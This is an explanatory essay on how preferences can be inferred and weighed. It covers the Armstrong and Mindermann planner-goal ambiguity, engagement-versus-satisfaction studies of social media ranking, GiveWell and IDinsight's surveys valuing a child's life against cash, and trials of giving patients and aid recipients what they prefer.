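If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly irrational, because it always picks the worst action for its own goal. So the woman in the park may love trees and be good at getting what she loves, or she may hate trees and be as bad as possible at avoiding them. Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

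Every goal fits her behaviour, since her planner might ignore its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, under at least one of these goals it will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do, doesn't reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and goal by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. By this measure, the reversed pair is hardly more complicated than the original, since it needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Some absurd pairs are very simple. For example, the goal might give 1 point to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, so that nothing the person does counts as a mistake.

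A sensible description is longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to include why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible descriptions are longer, but they do not prove it. Their measure also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable", although the reversal of planner and goal holds in any language.

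They also give an example in which both explanations are believable. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards. She calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning pair. Her call is sensible under either goal, even though the goals are opposites. Someone who watched her play when she knew Bob's cards could probably tell which goal she had, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

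### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a sensible way to pursue a goal and cannot come from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A helper has to decide which ones to adopt when, for example, a man sets his alarm for six every night, meaning to go running, and turns it off every morning.

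If a person stays in bed when his alarm rings instead of going for a run, a helper that assumes he is fully rational will conclude that he prefers sleeping to running at that moment. This assumption makes preferences easy to infer, but it rules out the possibility that he failed to do what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person who misses a goal within his reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

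The logit model allows only for random failures. If the man's lapses were random, he would sometimes go running, so after a month of turned-off alarms the helper would conclude with great confidence that he prefers to sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes mislead the model in this way.

Evans and colleagues estimated people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. The helper could then treat the alarm as evidence that the man wants to run, and turning it off as the effect of a bias. But the researcher has to decide which biases to include, and whether to trust the man's evening plans or his morning choices. If the researcher decides wrongly, the helper could wake the man when he needs the sleep.

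A helper could instead rely on people's own judgements about which of their choices are mistakes. These judgements vary between cultures and can change with the order of the questions. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare criterion that excludes choices people make in misleading conditions, but applying it also requires judging which conditions mislead.

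The assumption that people are roughly rational is easiest to defend for familiar choices whose results they soon see, such as which route to walk home. It is harder to defend when someone has designed the options to prompt a quick reaction.

### What clicks reveal

Social media companies choose what to show people largely by predicting what they will click on, watch or reply to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. They argue that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could make this mistake.

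In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which responds to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which considers whether the visit is worth the time. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, so it enjoys 1/(1−q) items on average. With probability p, the impulsive side makes the user continue even if the reflective side is done. This adds an average of p/(1−p) items at the end of the visit, which take time and give the reflective side nothing.

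Items per visit = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and the company makes its content steadily more "moreish" by raising p.

| p | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

If the company judges its content by the length of visits, the content will seem to improve steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest visits leave the user with no net benefit. But the company could also have reached the same 15 items per visit by offering content that held the reflective side's interest for longer. With p at 0 and q at 14/15, those 15 items would give the user a net benefit of 7.5.

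Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to stop consuming. For this content, longer visits go with greater benefit up to a point and less benefit after it. Their model shows that engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit, but not how often it is. They resolve the conflict within the user by assuming that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so a user who keeps returning must expect to gain something. Repeat visits would be weaker evidence of this for people who open the app out of habit.

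*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

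They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

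The overall difference was small and in the algorithm's favour, so these results do not support the claim that engagement ranking gives people mostly what they dislike. They do suggest that time spent on the site is a poor guide to which political tweets people want. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and Milli and colleagues measured their feeds at one point in time.

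Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest from the roughly twenty collected. This selection contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both selections. People's considered preferences may therefore be partisan too, but twenty tweets per participant are too few to show what a whole platform would look like if it followed stated preferences.

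More recent studies have also found gaps between engagement and what people say they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers re-ranked participants' feeds according to the values they wanted to see, and found that the new order did not correlate with the engagement order. Of 19 values, hedonism and stimulation were the most prominent in the original feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to build a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants judged these feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the feeds drew on more reliable sources. But the study excluded people whose clicks already matched their stated preferences, so it cannot show how common the gap is. People may also choose more responsibly for an imaginary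 person than for themselves.

People's clicks also depend on what a platform has recently encouraged them to do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose. The recommendation system learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds, and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. The researchers suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover tastes that users have had no chance to show. However, a lasting rise in engagement could mean the system has found something people value or merely something they find hard to stop watching.

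Some platforms now train their recommendations partly on users' answers to questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The system uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from pairs of videos with different answers, and keeps part of the model separate so that the far more numerous clicks do not outweigh the answers. In a seven-day randomised test in two parts of the app, reported satisfaction rose by 0.9 percent in one and 0.5 percent in the other, and watch time rose by about half a percent in each.

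Facebook has made a similar change to Reels, its short-video feed. It asks users "How well does this video match your interests?" and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that using the answers increased both engagement and satisfaction.

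Both companies are reporting on their own products, and Kuaishou measured success partly with the same question it had used for training. Still, the Kuaishou test suggests that a company can make people somewhat more satisfied without losing their attention, at least for a week. However, Kuaishou gets less than one answer for every 10,000 video views, because it shows the question on about 0.5 percent of views and fewer than 2 percent of those viewers respond. For nearly every video someone watches, the company has to predict whether that person would say they were satisfied.

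## Asking people what they prefer

A health service choosing between hip operations and cancer drugs needs to know how much people would give up for each, and so does a charity choosing between medicine and cash. Asking people whether they were satisfied, as Kuaishou does with its videos, reveals little about this. Their choices rarely reveal it either, because hardly anyone buys a year of good health or chooses an aid programme for their village. Researchers therefore describe the options and ask people about them. They use several kinds of question, each with its own way of turning answers into numbers.

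### From answers to numbers

In contingent valuation, researchers describe something and ask people the most they would pay for it. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight did this in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities to donors. Interviewers asked people to imagine a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would lower the risk to 15 in 1,000. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), respondents would pay $204 on average to protect a child under five. If 1,000 families each paid this, they would spend about $204,000 and five fewer children would die, which comes to about $40,800 per death averted. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, because nobody has put a price on any particular child. It depends on what people can afford as well as on what they want,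 which is a problem when economists compare rich people with poor ones.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between packages instead of naming an amount. Researchers vary the contents of the packages to learn what trade-offs people will make. IDinsight asked respondents to choose between two programmes for their community. Programme A would save the lives of six children under five and give $1,000 each to five very poor families. Programme B would save five children and give $1,000 each to a larger number of families. Suppose a man picks A when B helps 35 families, but picks B when it helps 45. He then values saving one more child at more than 30 extra cash transfers and less than 40, or between $30,000 and $40,000.

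Researchers usually fit the logit model to everyone's choices together. If a is the utility of saving one more child and b is the utility of one more transfer, the gap in utility between A and B is a − b × extra transfers. A child's life is therefore worth a/b transfers. With that many extra transfers, the model predicts that half of people will choose each programme.

Health economists often score states of health on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In the time trade-off, a researcher asks a man to imagine ten years with severe arthritis followed by death, and then offers him a shorter life in full health. The researcher varies its length until he no longer minds which he gets. If this happens at seven years, the score h for a year with arthritis follows:

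10 × h = 7 × 1, so h = 0.7

Curing his arthritis for those ten years would add 0.3 "quality-adjusted life years" each year, or three in total. A drug that gave someone else three extra years in full health would add the same amount.

This calculation assumes that every year of life counts equally to him. If each year counts about 5 percent less than the one before, he loses less by giving up the last three, and his answer implies a score of about 0.75.

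The standard gamble uses the same method as the traveller's score for Bangkok. The man chooses between living with arthritis for certain and a treatment that cures him with probability p and otherwise kills him at once. If he is indifferent when p is 0.9, the score for arthritis is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. In the time trade-off, the same man could accept seven healthy years in place of ten with arthritis, which gives a score of 0.7, because he may dislike arthritis a great deal and dread the gamble even more. A health service that used the gamble would then value curing his arthritis for a year at 0.1, a third of the 0.3 it would get from the time trade-off. The score can also depend on whether the researcher asks patients or members of the public.

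### Weighing the parts of a life

If surveys show that a country's citizens have become happier but less secure, officials need a way to weigh happiness against security to tell whether people are better off. Economists use prices as weights when they add up goods such as apples and haircuts to measure national income, because a shopper who buys both will adjust her spending until the last dollar she spends on each is worth the same to her. Happiness and security have no prices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, proposed to get the weights from people's stated preferences, by asking them to choose between happiness and security.

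The researchers compiled a list of 136 aspects of life from works of philosophy, psychology and economics, including happiness, achievements, freedoms, morality and the well-being of others. They recruited more than 4,600 American internet users, a diverse group but not representative of the country. Each respondent chose between pairs of imaginary options that differed only in how they rated on a few aspects. The researchers picked the aspects and the sizes of the differences at random, which let them estimate how much each aspect affected people's choices.

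Suppose researchers found that one step up in family happiness adds 0.6 to an option's utility and one step up in freedom of choice adds 0.3. A woman whose family happiness fell by one step while her freedom rose by one step would be worse off by 0.3 and need another step of freedom to make up the loss. These weights are reliable only for small changes, because someone who already has plenty of freedom may care less about getting more.

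Happiness, life satisfaction and health were among the aspects with the largest weights. But Benjamin and colleagues found weights at least as large for several aspects that surveys measure less often: the well-being and happiness of one's family, financial and physical security, morality and meaning, and having options in life. When respondents voted on policies for the whole nation, they also gave a lot of weight to political rights, other people's morality and compassion for the poor.

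This method assumes that people's stated preferences match their true ones on average, which Benjamin and colleagues concede is "surely wrong". They still think it is better to rely on what people say about their own lives than on experts' opinions. They also point out that hypothetical questions may draw out more considered preferences than daily life does, or the preferences people would like to have. This is an advantage if considered preferences are the best guide to a person's good, but a drawback if respondents describe themselves as more high-minded than they are.

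Researchers in Israel later shortened the list to 27 aspects and put similar questions to a representative sample of 1,032 people. The happiness of one's family, physical health, mental health and the quality of one's marriage had the largest weights, and the overall ranking was fairly close to the American one. Men gave more weight than women to the quality of their romantic relationship, while women gave more weight to health and personal safety. People over 42 gave more weight to health than younger people did.

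The widest gap was over spirituality and connection to God, which had one of the largest weights among religious Jews and a negative weight among secular Jews. An official who used a national average weight would undervalue spirituality for religious Jews and count it as a benefit to secular Jews, who would rather have less of it.

For some aspects of well-being, people who already had a lot gave less weight to having more, as economists would expect. For other aspects, they gave more weight to having more, perhaps because someone who cares about her family, for example, has already put more effort into those relationships. A helper who assumed that people most want what they lack would misjudge their preferences in these cases.

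### Saving a child or giving cash

GiveWell compares charities that prevent deaths with charities that give money to poor families, so it has to decide how to weigh one benefit against the other. Until 2019 it asked its staff and used the median answer, which put the value of preventing a young child's death at about $14,000. It hired IDinsight to find out how people in the communities these charities serve would weigh the two. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes IDinsight's survey of 1,820 low-income people. They each consumed an average of $329 worth of goods a year, and 44 percent could read and write.

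IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) reports that people's answers implied that preventing the death of a child under five was worth between $38,000 and $115,000, depending on the question. Contingent valuation gave about $40,800, and the choice experiment gave $91,049. IDinsight's central estimate, $65,906, is the average of these two.

GiveWell measures benefits in units of doubling one person's consumption for a year. To convert the survey's values into these units, IDinsight divided them by $286, an estimate of what a recipient of cash from the charity GiveDirectly consumes in a year. For example, $40,763 becomes 143 units. GiveWell had not yet checked this assumption when it published the results. The table shows how GiveWell compared the survey's results with its own weights.

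| Source of the weight | Preventing the death of a child under 5 | Preventing the death of someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, contingent valuation | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice experiment | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell's new weights moved towards the survey's four weights but stayed below all of them. GiveWell said it was responding both to the survey and to separate arguments for giving health more weight. It also calculated that other plausible weights would make little difference to its near-term funding. IDinsight staff describe a larger effect in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, writing that respondents' preferences pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities.

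### The people who never chose the cash

Interviewers began the choice experiment by offering up to 100 extra cash transfers instead of saving one more child's life. When respondents kept choosing to save the child, the interviewers raised the number of transfers to 1,000 and then to 10,000, worth $10 million. About 38 percent of respondents chose the child every time, and 8 percent always chose the cash. The other 54 percent switched at some point, about half of them at $30,000 or less.

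An analyst could use these answers to support very different values. The median value would be below $30,000 if the analyst left out the 38 percent, and above $30,000 if the analyst counted everyone. To calculate an average, the analyst could assume that each of the 38 percent valued a child's life at $10 million, the amount they had turned down. The average for the whole sample would then be at least $3.8 million. But if those respondents meant that no amount would be enough, the analyst can't calculate an average.

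IDinsight included people who never switched in its estimate. It fitted the logit model to each respondent's first three choices, assuming that everyone had the same preferences and that differences between their answers were random. The estimated value is the point where the model predicts an even split, so these people can change it a lot.

Suppose everyone who is willing to switch does so between 10 and 100 extra transfers, spread evenly over that range. If everyone is willing, half of respondents have switched by 55 transfers, which makes a child's life worth about $55,000. If 40 percent will never switch, respondents split evenly at 85 transfers, or $85,000. If more than half will never switch, no number of transfers in the range produces an even split, and the estimate depends on extending the model's curve beyond the range the interviewers asked about.

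Something like this seems to have happened in Ghana, where 52 percent of respondents never switched and the estimate was $200,877, twice the largest amount in IDinsight's choices. In Kenya, 24 percent never switched and the estimate was $14,499, close to the value GiveWell's staff had already chosen. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, with standard errors of about $1.35 million for Ghana and $67,000 for Kenya. Even the combined estimate of $91,049 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $4,500 to $178,000.

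The same difficulty arose when interviewers asked people to choose between saving different numbers of people of different ages. Many respondents always saved the younger group, no matter how many older people they could have saved instead. The model therefore gave an adult aged 19 to 40 about a ninth of the value of a child under five, and gave people over 40 a negative value, as though saving them did harm. Redfern and colleagues don't take the negative value literally, because no respondent argued that older people's lives were bad for the community. In contingent valuation, respondents said they would pay only about 1.2 times as much to protect a child under five as to protect themselves.

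### Biases and attempts to remove them

Researchers worry most about hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they would actually do. GiveWell noticed that people in poor countries usually pay little for preventive medicine, which seems inconsistent with the large sums that respondents named. But buyers may not know how well a medicine works, so they may spend little even if they value their health highly. In its early pilots, IDinsight tried to infer values from demand for health products. It gave up because people's answers followed the usual prices of familiar products, and people did not always trust unfamiliar ones.

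Prices influenced some of the survey's answers too. Interviewers asked 675 respondents why they would pay different amounts for themselves and for their child, and 72 mentioned what medicine costs in the shops. One said they would not pay more for a child because children's medicine is always cheaper. This answer reveals what the respondent thinks is a normal price, but little about how much the child's safety matters to them.

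Poor families may also name a low figure because they have no money to hand. To reduce this problem, interviewers let respondents spread the payments over ten years, in monthly or yearly instalments. Some respondents still answered according to what they could afford at the time.

Another common fault is insensitivity to scale. If a medicine prevents twice as many deaths, people should be willing to pay about twice as much for it, as long as the sums are small compared with their income. Redfern and colleagues report that respondents asked first about a reduction in risk of 10 in 1,000 would pay only 48 percent more than those asked first about 5 in 1,000 ($668 against $452, adjusted for local prices). The implied value of preventing a death was therefore about $67,000 in the first group and $90,000 in the second. In an earlier pilot with 94 people, making a medicine 30 times as effective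 only about doubled the amount people would pay. Had IDinsight used the larger reduction in its main survey, it could have reported a value of life one-fifteenth as high.

When the same people answered both questions, they were willing to pay 92 percent more for the more effective medicine. They may have based their second answer on their first. If so, they had a reasonable sense of how the two medicines compared but only a vague idea of what either was worth.

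Only 34 percent of respondents saw at first that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000, though more than nine in ten got it right after one or two explanations. IDinsight trained respondents with examples such as lotteries and with grids of 1,000 figures, then excluded the 37 percent who failed at least one of four checks. The amounts people would pay were still not proportional to the risk. Excluding people also means that the results describe only those who are better with numbers.

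The choice experiment uses numbers of children and families instead of small probabilities, and 88 percent of respondents passed its checks. But it may give people more reason to say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. GiveWell suspected that some respondents chose the child because choosing money would have made them look callous. IDinsight compared people's choices with the reasons they gave, but people who chose an answer to look good could also have given reasons that made them look good.

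### The 2025 pilots and GiveWell's later decisions

In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to review newer research and try out better questions. One reason for the grant, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, was that GiveWell's weights depend heavily on how it treats the people who never switch. IDinsight began with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, then ran larger pilots in Machakos, also in Kenya, and Bahraich, in northern India.

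IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes how interviewers tried to reduce hypothetical bias and misunderstanding. They gave people more time to think and read them a "cheap talk" script, which warns that people often answer imaginary questions differently from real ones. To reduce misunderstanding, they asked people to explain the question back to them and say how certain they were of their answers.

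IDinsight also tried two ways of rewarding honest answers. In inferred valuation, respondents say what they think other people would choose, which gives them less reason to protect their own image. In the Bayesian truth serum, respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's. They earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to think it more widespread than others do, so answering truthfully usually gives them the best chance of earning more.

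None of these methods made people's answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would save one more child rather than provide any number of cash transfers, almost the same share as six years earlier. When IDinsight asked people to choose between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone chose family planning, however much cash was offered. IDinsight concluded that the contingent valuation questions from 2019 were still the best way to ask about deaths and income.

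The new methods could help only people who had misunderstood the question, answered carelessly or hidden their real view. If most of those who never switched had understood the question and meant what they said, the methods had little to correct. The pilots may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement. GiveWell planned for 100 people in each country, and in a sample that size, a share of 25 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

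GiveWell has not published new weights in response to the pilots. Its most recent weights, last updated in July 2025 (GiveWell, 2025), still start from the value of 100 it chose in 2019. They vary with age and are 84 for a newborn, 134 for a child of five to nine, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. The age pattern comes mainly from a 2020 survey of about 70 of GiveWell's largest donors, which GiveWell combined with rough stand-ins for the views of its staff and of the people in the IDinsight survey. GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and says that doubling the value of extra consumption could lead it to fund more programmes that raise incomes and fewer that save lives.

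When it paid for the pilots, GiveWell estimated a 70 percent chance that it would fund a full follow-up survey by the end of 2025. By March 2026 it had not recorded whether it had done so. IDinsight understands that GiveWell plans to add questions about preferences to other surveys and to study the choices people make in real life. In July 2026 GiveWell hired IDinsight and another research organisation, Innovations for Poverty Action, to run surveys over the next three years. It expects to spend between $6 million and $20 million on this work, according to its *Survey Delivery Units* (2026). It did not announce a new survey of preferences.

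### Is refusing to trade a mistake?

The 38 percent may have refused because they misunderstood the question. IDinsight's checks cannot rule this out. They tested whether people chose a programme that was better in every way over a worse one, and whether people gave the same answer when the interviewer repeated a question. Anyone who always picks the programme that saves more lives will pass both. The reasons people gave are better evidence of whether they understood. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* found that many respondents argued either that a child might go on to achieve a great deal or that, because life has a value of its own, no amount of money could justify passing up the chance to save one.

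The second argument is a moral view that philosophers would recognise. People who hold it aren't mistaken just because their answer doesn't fit the logit model. Explaining the question again would probably not change their minds, which is consistent with what happened in the pilots.

Redfern and colleagues found that other people refused because they doubted that the cash would reach poor families or that the families would spend it well. These respondents didn't believe the interviewer's description of the programme, and might have chosen differently if they had. Researchers should therefore ask people why they refuse and count the two groups separately.

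Researchers can report the moral refusals accurately by stating what share of people would always save the child and leaving that share out of any average. Recording the refusals as an infinite price would be wrong, because people in the same survey named limited sums for reducing a small risk to themselves or their own children. A mother can consistently believe that her community should never let a child die to save money and still decline to spend everything she has on making her own child slightly safer.

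How much weight a helper should give such refusals depends on why the helper asks people what they prefer. People who refuse are expressing a view about what the community ought to do, so a charity learns little from their refusals about how much $1,000 improves a family's life. But if the charity thinks people should have a say in how others spend money on their behalf, it has good reason to count the refusals, much as it would count votes. GiveWell raised a similar question about its own survey and noted that the answer depends partly on whether one accepts the respondents' moral reasoning.

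Refusals cause a similar problem in the time trade-off. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis will not give up a single day of life to be free of it, because she thinks it is wrong to trade away time she has been given. Her answer gives her condition a score of 1, the same as full health. A health service that relied on this score would conclude that curing her arthritis would do her no good, although she may be in pain every day.

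## Trials of giving people what they prefer

Someone can know what a person prefers without knowing whether acting on it will do that person any good. Researchers can test this by giving some people what they prefer and others something else, then comparing how well the two groups do. They need a measure other than the preference itself, such as depression scores, family assets or reported happiness.

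What a trial can establish depends on why preferences matter. Suppose a man gets the job he wanted and is less happy a year later. On the evidential view, his unhappiness suggests that his preference was a poor guide to what was good for him. On the constitutive view, his unhappiness counts against the job only if he also wanted to be happy. Trials that measure happiness therefore test the evidential view more directly than the constitutive one, though they assume that happiness is part of what is good for people. Trials bear on the constitutive view mainly when researchers measure something the participants wanted, such as relief from depression, or ask them later whether they would make the same choice again.

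### Patients who receive the treatment they prefer

If patients who chose their treatment do better than patients who were assigned one, the choice may not be the cause, because people with firm preferences may already differ from other people. *Patient preference for intraoperative opioid strategy and early postoperative recovery* (2026) describes a trial in which surgical patients who stated a preference about opioids reported better recovery soon after surgery. The researchers point out that these patients may simply have been more confident or more involved in their care.

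Researchers have two ways around this problem. In a fully randomised preference trial, they ask every patient which treatment they would prefer, then assign treatments at random. In a doubly randomised trial, they randomly select which patients may choose their treatment, then assign treatments at random to the rest. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) describes the doubly randomised trial as the only design that measures the effect of choosing. In a fully randomised trial, patients who don't get the treatment they preferred may do worse because they are disappointed.

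Johnson and colleagues collected 30 studies of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, with 7,055 participants, and pooled results from the two stronger study designs. Across 18 studies, depression fell 0.17 standard deviations further (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27) among patients who chose their treatment or happened to get the one they preferred than among other patients. If improvements follow a bell curve, a random patient from the first group would improve more than a random patient from the second about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if preferences made no difference.

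Preferences also affected whether patients finished treatment. Across 17 studies, the odds of dropping out were 1.46 times as high for patients who had no choice or did not get their preference. At that ratio, if 20 percent of patients drop out of a treatment they prefer, about 27 percent would drop out of one they did not choose or prefer.

Three earlier meta-analyses also found that patients are more likely to stick with a treatment they prefer, but their results differ on whether getting that treatment helps patients recover. The three are *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018); *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes* (Windle and colleagues, 2020); and *The Effects of Patient Preference on Clinical Outcome, Satisfaction and Adherence* (Eigenhuis, van Buuren and colleagues, 2024).

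| Meta-analysis | Studies and participants | Effect on clinical outcomes (standard deviations) | Effect on staying in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift and colleagues | 53 studies, over 16,000 people | 0.28 | Odds of dropout 1.79 times as high without the preferred treatment |
| Windle and colleagues | 29 studies, 5,294 people | None detected | Risk of dropout 0.62 times as high with it |
| Eigenhuis and colleagues | 26 trials, 3,670 people | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | Odds of adherence 1.55 times as high with it |
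| Johnson and colleagues | 30 studies, 7,055 people | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27), depression only | Odds of dropout 1.46 times as high without it |

Johnson and colleagues think the earlier reviews disagreed because they mixed trial designs, including trials in which patients who refused random assignment took the treatment they wanted. The doubly randomised trials give mixed results. Johnson and colleagues report that a 2019 meta-analysis by Delevry and Le, which covered pain as well as mental health, found a larger benefit in these trials (0.27 standard deviations) than in its whole sample (0.18). Johnson and colleagues' own review included seven doubly randomised trials that measured depression. Three of them, with 352 participants altogether, found a benefit. One of these, with 38 participants, tested letting women with depression exercise at an intensity they preferred. The other four trials,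 with 821 participants altogether, found no benefit. One of these tested cognitive behavioural therapy and yoga with 500 older people who worried a lot, only some of whom could choose between the two.

These trials could easily have missed a small benefit. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.17, a trial needs roughly 1,100 participants. If two treatments are equally popular, half of the patients who cannot choose will get the one they prefer by chance, so the trial will measure only about half of the benefit of getting a preferred treatment. Johnson and colleagues rated six of the 30 studies they reviewed as high quality, and only half of the studies followed patients after treatment ended.

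Trials of treatments for back, neck and shoulder pain help separate the benefit of getting a preferred treatment from the harm of being disappointed. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) pooled individual records from eight such trials with 1,594 patients, more than half of whom had no preference. Patients who got the treatment they preferred improved by 0.16 standard deviations more than patients with no preference. For comparison, exercise as a treatment for back pain had an effect of 0.34 in a large British trial. Patients who did not get their preference did about as well as those who had none, so disappointment seems to have done little harm. But the difference of 0.15 between patients who got their preference and those who did not could have arisen by chance.

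All of these patients knew which treatment they were having and rated their own pain or disability. Someone pleased with her treatment may rate her pain lower without having less of it. In a more recent study without random assignment, *Receiving preferred treatments may improve low back pain outcomes* (2026), patients who got the treatment they preferred also reported less stress, anxiety and depression. Their disability scores fell 4.6 points more than other patients', although the researchers considered 12.7 points the smallest change that matters clinically.

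Most patients presumably want therapy or tablets because they want to get better. So these trials test whether patients can tell which treatment will work for them, or try harder with one they like, more than whether satisfying a preference is good in itself. A defender of the constitutive view who counts only things wanted for their own sake would also look mainly at recovery. There is little evidence that stronger preferences matter more, though one might expect this on either view. Johnson and colleagues report that in a trial of 60 patients by Raue and colleagues, those with stronger preferences were more likely to start and continue treatment but did not become less depressed. Dunlop and colleagues found that the strength of patients' preferences made no difference to how many recovered.

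### Recipients who direct their own help

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays agencies to send care workers to disabled people at home. In the Cash and Counseling experiment, Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey gave randomly selected participants a monthly budget to spend on their own care instead of agency care. They could hire attendants, including relatives, or buy equipment and adapt their homes, and counsellors helped them manage the money. *Meeting the demographic challenges ahead* reports that people given a budget had fewer unmet needs and were more satisfied than people with agency care, and that their care cost Medicaid about the same. Their care was also at least as safe, judging by health problems and accidents related to their disabilities.

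The programme also helped relatives. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities* describes interviews with up to 1,433 caregivers ten months after random assignment. Caregivers in the budget group reported less emotional, physical and financial strain, and those who lived with the person they cared for provided fewer hours of care.

Satisfaction with care comes close to measuring preference satisfaction, since people who arrange their own care tend to arrange what they want. The caregivers' strain is more independent evidence, but the budgets did more than let people follow their preferences. A woman could use hers to pay a daughter who already looked after her for nothing, which would improve the daughter's finances even if the care stayed the same.

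*Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019) reports that more than 1.1 million Americans were managing their own services by 2019. England has a similar scheme called Direct Payments. *The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults* (Zhang and Forder, 2025) cites extensive research showing that self-directed care improves well-being, especially for younger adults, but notes that other researchers doubt whether older people benefit as much. Hiring and supervising carers also takes work, which some people who want different care don't want to do.

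*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (Shapiro, 2019) separated the effect of following preferences from the effect of giving cash. The trial compared farming advice, subsidised farm supplies and gifts of poultry with cash equal to the cost of each programme. Before anyone received anything, Shapiro asked recipients how much cash they would value as much as the programme. If the poultry cost $100 per family, for example, someone who would want $130 in its place prefers the poultry, and someone who would accept $60 prefers the cash. Shapiro then assigned cash or a programme at random, so some people got the option they valued more and others did not.

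In a summary on the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics trials, Shapiro reports that after six months, receiving what they preferred had no effect on people's consumption, food security, assets, psychological well-being or feelings of autonomy. He says he can rule out effects of any meaningful size. This is strong evidence against relying on such valuations to predict who will benefit from which programme, at least over six months. Recipients may have been guessing about programmes they had never tried, or the options may have been about equally useful to most families. On the constitutive view, a woman who got the poultry she wanted could still have benefited in a way these measures would not detect.

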